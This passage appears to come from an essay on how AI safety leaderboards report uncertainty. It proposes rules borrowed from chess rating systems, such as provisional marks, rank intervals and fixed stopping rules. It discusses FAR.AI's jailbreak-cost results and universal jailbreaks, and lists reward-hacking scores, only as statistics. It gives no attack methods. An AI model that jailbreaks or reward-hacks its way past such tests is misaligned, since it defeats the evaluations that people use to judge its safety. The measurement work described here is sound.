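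That dependence probably doesn't threaten the gap between the two stronger models and the two weaker ones. Every model faced the same attacks, so McNemar's test applies, and all the disagreements between a weaker and a stronger model go in the same direction. Four models make six pairs, and after a Bonferroni correction, eight independent disagreements in one direction are enough for significance. The gap therefore holds unless the hundreds of working attacks amount to fewer than eight independent ones.

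The $14,000 figure needs more care, because FAR.AI found no successful attack from which to calculate an average. If the figure is roughly the cost of running every attack once, a model with a true average cost of $14,000 would remain unbroken 37% of the time, and some models that are cheaper to break would also remain unbroken. By the rule of three, the 95% lower limit on the average cost would be about $4,700, still more than 15 times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results give no reason to rank Claude Fable 5 above or below GPT-5.6 Sol.

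Chance can also make an attack look like a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, or perhaps 50 to 100 for each attack on each model. Spread over several domains, that may be only about 20 requests per domain. An attack that works half the time would succeed on at least 16 of 20 requests in about 0.6% of tests. If all 1,500 attacks were that good, about nine would pass as universal by chance. This is the winner's curse again, and retesting the apparent successes on fresh requests would remove most of these false positives. Nine false positives would make little difference to a model with hundreds of real universal jailbreaks, but they could make a fairly safe model look easy to break.

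All these costs are for a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI reports that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. If expertise helps more against some models than others, testing with expert attackers could produce a different ranking. FAR.AI also says that the absence of a universal jailbreak on its leaderboard doesn't certify a model as secure.

### The six boards side by side

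Gray Swan has two rows because its benchmark and its contest produce different kinds of evidence. The last two columns give the author's own conclusions after correcting for comparisons between all pairs of models on each board.

| Board | Independent evidence | Uncertainty published | Holds up | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Leaderboard | 904 scenarios, fewer with clustering | 95% intervals, paired tests, Bonferroni correction | 216 of 276 pairs | about 21 of 23 pairs of neighbours |
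| Arena agent safety | 735 requests, worth about 1,200 runs per model | intervals are Arena's general policy | 3.6% against 8.4% | at least 7 of the 12 gaps from second place to fourteenth |
| Arena Alignment Index | at most about 3,300 sessions per model | intervals are Arena's general policy | 87.9 against 83.2, probably | 83.2 against 82.7 |
| Gray Swan reward hacking | 25 scenarios | confidence intervals | 0.8% against 14.1% or more | 0.8% against 1.1%, 4.1% or 8.0% |
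| Gray Swan Hazard Hunt | 4,508 testers, of whom 1,179 succeeded | none confirmed | 0.3% against 11.4% | probably at least 20 of 23 pairs of neighbours |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | prompts from five tests | none confirmed | large leads on both refusing and answering | most neighbours, and pairs whose order depends on the weights |
| FAR.AI | about 1,500 related attacks | a lower bound for two models | the two stronger models against the two weaker ones | Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol |

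## Reporting standards drawn from chess and other games

Most safety leaderboards don't show which positions are well supported by the data. Chess has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because new players join the rating lists every month after only a few games. Its governing bodies, websites and engine testers have rules for when a rating based on so few games counts, and a safety leaderboard could adapt most of these rules.

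### The first few games

The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), requires a new player to play at least five games against rated opponents before getting a published rating. The games may come from several tournaments within 26 months. The five-game minimum keeps one or two lucky games from producing a rating.

A perfect score poses the same problem as a safety test with no failures, because the best-fitting rating is infinite. FIDE's conversion table treats a perfect score as a lead of 800 points over the opponents' average rating, so five wins against opponents rated 1,700 would put a newcomer at 2,500, which is grandmaster level. FIDE therefore adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1,800. The newcomer then has 6 points from 7 games against an average opponent of 1,729, and starts at 2,038. FIDE also caps initial ratings at 2,200.

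Two draws add one point from two games, so the equivalent for an AI model is to add one failure and one safe answer to its record. A model with no failures on 200 prompts would have an adjusted rate of 1 in 202, or 0.5%, and a model with none on 20 prompts would have 1 in 22, or 4.5%. Model A, with 6 failures in 200, would have 3.5%, so the model with 20 prompts would no longer rank above it. These adjusted rates are the Bayesian posterior means under a flat prior.

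FIDE also lets new ratings move faster. The step size K is 40 until a player has completed 30 games, then 20, and 10 once the player has reached 2,400. A win against an equal opponent therefore adds 20 points to a newcomer's rating and 5 to a top player's. FIDE prints each player's K in its monthly list, so readers can see which ratings may still jump.

The US federation is more explicit. US Chess explains in *Why doesn't the number after the '/' match* that it publishes a rating after four games but treats it as provisional for the first 25, and prints it with the number of games played, so 1213/16 is a rating of 1213 based on 16 games. Only players with established ratings can enter its Top 100 lists.

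The number of games counted can differ from the number played. If a player already has a rating from another system, US Chess counts it as up to ten extra games. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) reduces this credit as the old rating ages. In its worked example, a rating that would have counted as ten games counts as about six after nearly two and a half years. The system also sets the step size using an "effective" number of games, which is often lower than the real number. A player rated 1,700 with 30 games has 20 effective games. Safety leaderboards need the same distinction, since 200 prompts from 20 templates may be equivalent to only 40 independent ones.

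### Thresholds on precision

The number of games played is only a rough measure of a rating's precision, because a game between mismatched players gives little information about either player's strength. Lichess, a free chess website, instead uses the rating deviation, the standard error of a Glicko rating. It puts a question mark after provisional ratings. The cutoff is a deviation of 110, according to a user's post on its forum, *Highest possible standard deviation?*. The *Frequently Asked Questions* page of PlayStrategy, another games site, gives the same mark and cutoff, and adds that the mark can return after about a year without play.

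The Lichess leaderboard is stricter, requiring at least 30 rated games, one of them in the past week, and a deviation below 75 in standard chess. A deviation of 75 gives a 95% margin of about 147 points either way, compared with 216 at the provisional cutoff of 110. Against evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings, a player would need roughly 10 games to get below 110 and 20 to get below 75, but many more if most of the games were wins against beginners.

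### Error margins on chess-engine lists

Chess programs, called engines, play far more games than people, and the volunteers who test them publish more statistics. One volunteer group, CCRL (2026), publishes a blitz list covering 2,782 engines and 1,961,809 games. The list shows each engine's rating with an upper and a lower margin and the number of games. An engine's name appears in bold only after 300 games. Stockfish 17.1 led in May 2026 with 3,792 points, plus or minus 10. In a forum post that July, CCRL warned that early ratings often fluctuate widely and advised readers to consult other lists too.

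CCRL also prints a *likelihood of superiority*, the probability that one engine is really stronger than another. The same measure works for failure rates but is easy to misread. If every split of the disagreements is equally likely beforehand, Model A's likelihood of superiority over Model B is 91%, which looks like much stronger evidence than the McNemar p-value of 0.29 from the same eight disagreements. The measure also doesn't adjust for how someone chose the pair. If ten equally safe models had independent scores, the luckiest model's likelihood of superiority over the unluckiest would typically be about 98%. An interval for the difference, corrected for the number of pairs, is safer to print.

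Chess rating lists that print error margins can still give different ranks to engines whose ratings are too close to distinguish. On the March 2026 list in Werner (2026), *CEGT*, Obsidian 16.0 is 11th with 3,595 ± 9 points, and Alexandria 9.0 is 18th with 3,588 ± 11. They are seven places apart, but the seven-point difference between their ratings is smaller than either margin.

Some lists put a warning in the text instead. When a new version of the engine Lc0 took first place after 297 games, 39 points above its predecessor, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) announced the new leader and added that the engine needed more games. An earlier edition, *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020), at least states in its notes that the margins are 95% confidence intervals.

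### How Stockfish accepts a change

The developers of Stockfish, an open-source engine, test nearly every proposed change by playing the new version against the old one on volunteers' computers. They use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which fixes the stopping rule before the first game. The developer names two possible gains in strength, a lower one and an upper one, and the software keeps track of how well each explains the results:

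LLR = ln( probability of the results with the upper gain / probability with the lower gain )

The test passes if this log-likelihood ratio (LLR) reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. These limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps each kind of error to about 5%. The software can check the ratio after every batch of games because the limits allow for repeated checks. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the software uses a generalised version of the test that estimates unknowns such as the draw rate from the games, so the 5% guarantee is approximate.

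A change to Stockfish normally has to pass two tests, first in short games and then in longer ones. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) records a May 2026 change aimed at very long games. The first test compared a gain of 0 points with a gain of 2 on Stockfish's normalised scale and took 78,172 games, with 20,207 wins and 19,894 losses. The second compared gains of 0.5 and 2.5 points and took 44,360 games. A change that gained nothing would pass both tests at most about once in 400 attempts. The second test also deals with the winner's curse, since it uses fresh games.

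The same record includes a result that counts against the change. In 55,742 short games, the new version lost slightly more games than it won, for an estimated loss of 1.5 points, plus or minus 1.5. Stockfish analyses games in pairs, and the published counts imply that this halves the variance of the result. The new version's likelihood of superiority in short games was 2.3%, but it would have been about 8% if the games had been treated as independent.

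When developers only want to show that a simplification does no harm, they use different limits, with a lower gain of −1.75 points and an upper one of 0.25, much like a margin in equivalence testing. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250816-1001* (2025) records that the last of three tests took 288,312 games to approve the removal of a single condition, with 74,104 wins and 74,152 losses.

A developer could still get a bad change accepted by submitting it repeatedly, so Stockfish's *Creating my first test* limits this. Each test may contain only one idea. Developers may combine at most two changes that failed separately, and only if both are trivial. Failures stay on the record. For instance, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) lists a build that passed its short test and failed its long one.

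Other engine developers are less strict. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide to similar software called OpenBench, suggests that a change may deserve a rerun with tighter bounds if it failed but won clearly more games than it lost. The rerun gives the change another chance to pass by luck, so the nominal 5% error rate no longer applies to the whole procedure.

### Seven rules for a safety board

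| Practice in games | Problem | Rule for a safety board |
|---|---|---|
| Five games before a FIDE rating | A few lucky results | No rank below a stated number of independent cases |
| "1213/16" at US Chess, "?" at Lichess | New scores look settled | A provisional mark |
| "(T)" for tied positions at US Chess | Ranks imply differences | Shared ranks for models that the data don't separate |
| Margins and game counts at CCRL | Readers can't judge precision | A 95% interval and a case count beside every score |
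| Recent play required at Lichess | Old results go stale | Wider intervals or expiry |
| Stockfish's fixed limits | Stopping at a lucky moment | A stopping rule set before the test |
| Stockfish's public test records | Failures disappear | A list of every variant tested |

An operator can set the minimum number of test cases by calculating how high the true failure rate could be for a model that never fails in testing. The 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3% with 100 independent cases and 1% with 299. If the prompts come in families, the operator should first divide the number of prompts by the design effect. A limit on the width of the interval, as at Lichess, would also work and would handle clustering automatically.

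A leaderboard could mark a score as provisional if it is based on too few cases, if the developer picked the model from several private variants, or if nobody has yet checked the AI grader's error rates on that model's answers.

Safety leaderboards need a broader rule on shared ranks than chess has. US Chess marks exact ties but gives separate positions to players a single point apart. A safety leaderboard can instead print each model's rank interval. If it needs a single number, the usual choice is one plus the number of models certified safer, but this always gives the model the best position it could hold.

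Events matter more than dates in deciding when an AI model's score should **expire**. *FIDE Circuit Becomes 2-Year Qualification Cycle* reports that the former world champion Ding Liren dropped off the rating list after playing no classical games since losing the title. An AI model's score should instead expire when the developer changes the model, attackers find a new technique or the operator changes the grader.

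Changing a grader can alter a leaderboard drastically. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* recounts how Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions to its Open LLM Leaderboard in February 2025, because its software had rejected correct math answers over their formatting. The average score on the math test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. US Chess has a good procedure for such corrections. Before each monthly list, it recalculates all ratings back to 2004 but leaves published lists unchanged. A safety leaderboard could likewise regrade every stored answer and keep the old tables, with each table labelled with its grader's version.

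The **stopping rule** can be a fixed number of prompts or a sequential test like Stockfish's. To test whether model B is less safe than model A, an operator counts only the prompts that exactly one of them fails, as in McNemar's test. The sequential test can compare the hypothesis that A and B are equally likely to be the one that fails with the hypothesis that B is three times as likely as A. Each failure by B alone then adds ln(0.75/0.5), or 0.41, to the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), and each failure by A alone subtracts ln(0.5/0.25), or 0.69.

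After 200 prompts, B alone has failed 6 and A alone has failed 2. The total is 1.05, so the test continues. If the second hypothesis is true, the test will need a little over 20 disagreements on average, or about 550 prompts at the present rate. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 40 disagreements, or 1,000 prompts. The operator has to choose the pair and the direction in advance and keep supplying new prompts. Khosravi and Huo's method provides the same protection for ranks across a whole leaderboard.

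A **list of variants** should include withdrawn ones, with their scores. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes* cites a useful precedent for such documentation from the industry group MLCommons, whose benchmark submissions include system details, code, scripts and logs, depending on the division.

### The invented board before and after

This example uses the ten-model board, which combines the results of A to E from the rank-interval example with five less safe models, F to J. All ten have answered the same 200 prompts. A newly added eleventh model, K, has completed 40 prompts without a failure. F's developer privately tested six variants and published the best.

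Suppose, for simplicity, that in any pair of the ten models, the less safe one also fails on two-thirds of the cases the safer one fails, rounded up, as in the earlier figures for A to E. The operator ranks a model only after 100 independent cases, which is enough to rule out a failure rate above A's 3% if the model has no failures.

| Model | Before | Failures and cases | 95% interval | Rank interval | Variants tested |
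|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2nd, 3.0% | 6 of 200 | 1.4–6.4% | 1–3 | 1 |
| B | 3rd, 5.0% | 10 of 200 | 2.7–9.0% | 1–3 | 1 |
| C | 4th, 9.0% | 18 of 200 | 5.8–13.8% | 1–4 | 1 |
| D | 5th, 13.0% | 26 of 200 | 9.0–18.4% | 3–5 | 1 |
| E | 6th, 20.0% | 40 of 200 | 15.0–26.1% | 4–7 | 1 |
| F | 7th, 22.0% | 44 of 200 | 16.8–28.2% | 5–8? | 6 |
| G | 8th, 25.0% | 50 of 200 | 19.5–31.4% | 5–9 | 1 |
| H | 9th, 32.0% | 64 of 200 | 25.9–38.8% | 6–9 | 1 |
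| I | 10th, 35.0% | 70 of 200 | 28.7–41.8% | 7–10 | 1 |
| J | 11th, 45.0% | 90 of 200 | 38.3–51.9% | 9–10 | 1 |
| K | 1st, 0.0% | 0 of 40 | 0–8.8% | none yet? | 1 |

The old table ranked K first based on 40 prompts. The new table still shows K's score but doesn't rank it, and question marks show which results are provisional. F's question mark stays until the operator retests F on fresh prompts. Until then, any comparison with F is also provisional.

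Exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction find significant differences in 32 of the 45 pairs of models, but in none of the nine pairs that are adjacent in the ranking. The difference between A and C was significant on the five-model board, but here their p-value of 0.0042 just misses the cutoff of 0.0038, which is stricter because there are 45 comparisons instead of ten. A reader can still rule out seven of the ten ranked models as the safest, which is more than the old table could justify.

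### Where chess is a poor guide

A chess federation can't require 1,000 games from a newcomer, who has to find opponents, but a model can answer 1,000 prompts in an afternoon. There is therefore less excuse for small samples on safety leaderboards, and the five-game minimum in chess doesn't show how many prompts are enough. Leaderboards can also give every model the same prompts, which removes most of the need for the kind of correction that chess ratings make for the strength of opponents.

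A bigger difference is that a player's strength usually changes slowly, while a model's behaviour can change overnight with a new version. It makes sense for US Chess to let older ratings contribute to a new one, but an update that improves a model's coding could also undo part of its safety training, and results from the previous version wouldn't reveal that. Engine lists are the better precedent. Reckless 0.9.0 has its own entry on Werner's list, based on its own 2,500 games, and version 0.8.0 appears only for comparison. A safety leaderboard should likewise give each version of a model its own entry, based on its own results.

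A chess rating also treats all losses against the same opponent alike. On a safety leaderboard, one answer that helps somebody make a biological weapon matters more than a dozen rude ones, but an average failure rate gives each the same weight. Severe harms need a separate line that shows the number of cases and the upper limit on the failure rate alongside any rank. If a model passes all of only 50 severe-harm prompts, that upper limit is still 5.8%.

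Finally, a chess player who memorises openings plays better chess, but a model trained on the test prompts may be no safer on any others. The seven rules therefore do little good unless some of the test prompts stay secret.

Chess shows that people exploit scoring rules, which then have to change. FIDE used to treat a gap of more than 400 rating points as exactly 400, so a top player gained at least 0.8 points from any win over a much weaker opponent. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* reports that FIDE has counted the full gap for players rated 2,650 or more since October 2025. For them, beating an opponent rated 700 points lower is now worth 0.1 points. The operator of a live attack contest could face a similar problem if some models met mostly weak attackers.

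### Existing guidance and current practice

Some of these rules are already standard advice. Miller recommends reporting the number of prompts and clusters with every score, with the standard error in brackets beneath the score. For a pair of models, Miller's suggested table gives the difference, its standard error, a 95% interval and the correlation between the scores. This is enough to judge any one pair, but ranking ten models also requires rank intervals and a correction for multiple comparisons.

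Arawjo (2026) objects to standard errors on charts in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. A bar of one standard error either way captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers treat it as nearly certain to contain that value. When scores are independent and equally precise, two standard-error bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.16 for the difference, while two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to about 0.006.

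Arawjo found that developers who print error bars nearly always use standard errors, often without labelling them. The one exception Arawjo came across was a chart by the evaluator METR with labelled 95% intervals. Arawjo also suggests bars that fade out beyond the 95% limits, so that readers don't treat the limits as a sharp cutoff.

Miller's bracketed standard errors are fine in a table, where a reader may want to calculate with them. A safety board should still put the interval first, because the standard error is useless for a model with no failures.

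The US standards agency NIST gives more general guidance in the playbook for its AI risk framework. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes*, it asks evaluators to document why they chose a metric, whether the results generalise and which risks they didn't measure. A leaderboard should also state whether its intervals describe benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, the two targets in a more technical NIST report by Keller and colleagues.

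The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, Inspect, has a built-in function that computes the standard error, and Miller confirms that the function is correct. The institute's researchers also took part in a large review of benchmarks that recommends statistical methods for reporting uncertainty, as Quinn reported in *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks*.

Arawjo's figure that only 16% of benchmark papers report any statistics comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 and kept 445 benchmarks. For 27% of these, the test items were at least partly a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to collect. *EvalSafetyGap* rightly adds that not all differences reported without a statistical test are noise.

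The 16% may not describe today's safety leaderboards. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, left out those that companies released without peer review, and ended in 2024. A language model did the first round of screening and may have missed some papers. Among current boards, the Alignment Leaderboard already reports intervals and corrects its paired tests.

Published rank intervals are rarer still, but *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* reports them for a contest. In the English section, the winning team's 95% interval ran from 1st to 10th place, on a test of about 1,200 items. In the Chinese section, the winner's ran from 1st to 7th. These are bootstrap intervals, which can be too narrow near ties, so the real uncertainty may be greater. The organisers still named winners, but they conclude that uncertainty about ranks is an essential complement to the ranking itself.

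### Costs, and the risk of hiding in a tie

Most of the rules take very little work to follow. An operator who has kept the result for each prompt can calculate intervals, rank intervals and case counts in a few lines of code. Marks and lists of variants take some administrative work.

The main difficulty is getting larger samples. Separating A from B with 80% power would take about 1,700 shared prompts after correction for 45 pairs, more than eight times as many as the board has. Small differences can require far more data, and testing one change to Stockfish took over 120,000 games. Few operators of safety leaderboards could write that many good prompts, but they don't need to, because they can report that the data don't separate two models. They could also use any extra prompts only for the pairs that matter most, such as those among A, B and C, under a stopping rule set in advance.

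A strict minimum could keep new models off the board just when people most want information about them. The provisional mark avoids this problem because K's result still appears. Small developers would have more reason to complain if they had to pay for the extra tests, so the operator should pay for them or set a minimum that every entrant can meet.

Shared ranks also make it easier for developers of weak models to advertise a tie for first place. C failed three times as often as A, but its rank interval of 1–4 includes first place, so its developer could advertise a tie and leave out the printed failure rates.

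The board could also print how far each model might be behind the leader. For C, the gap is 6 points, with an uncorrected 95% interval of 2.2 to 9.8, so the board would print "possibly 10 points worse" next to "tied for first". It could also reserve the words "as safe as" for models that pass an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. With a margin of 2 points, C would fail, and so would B with only 200 prompts. A developer who wanted to make the claim would then have a reason to ask for a larger test, whereas the present system rewards a smaller one.
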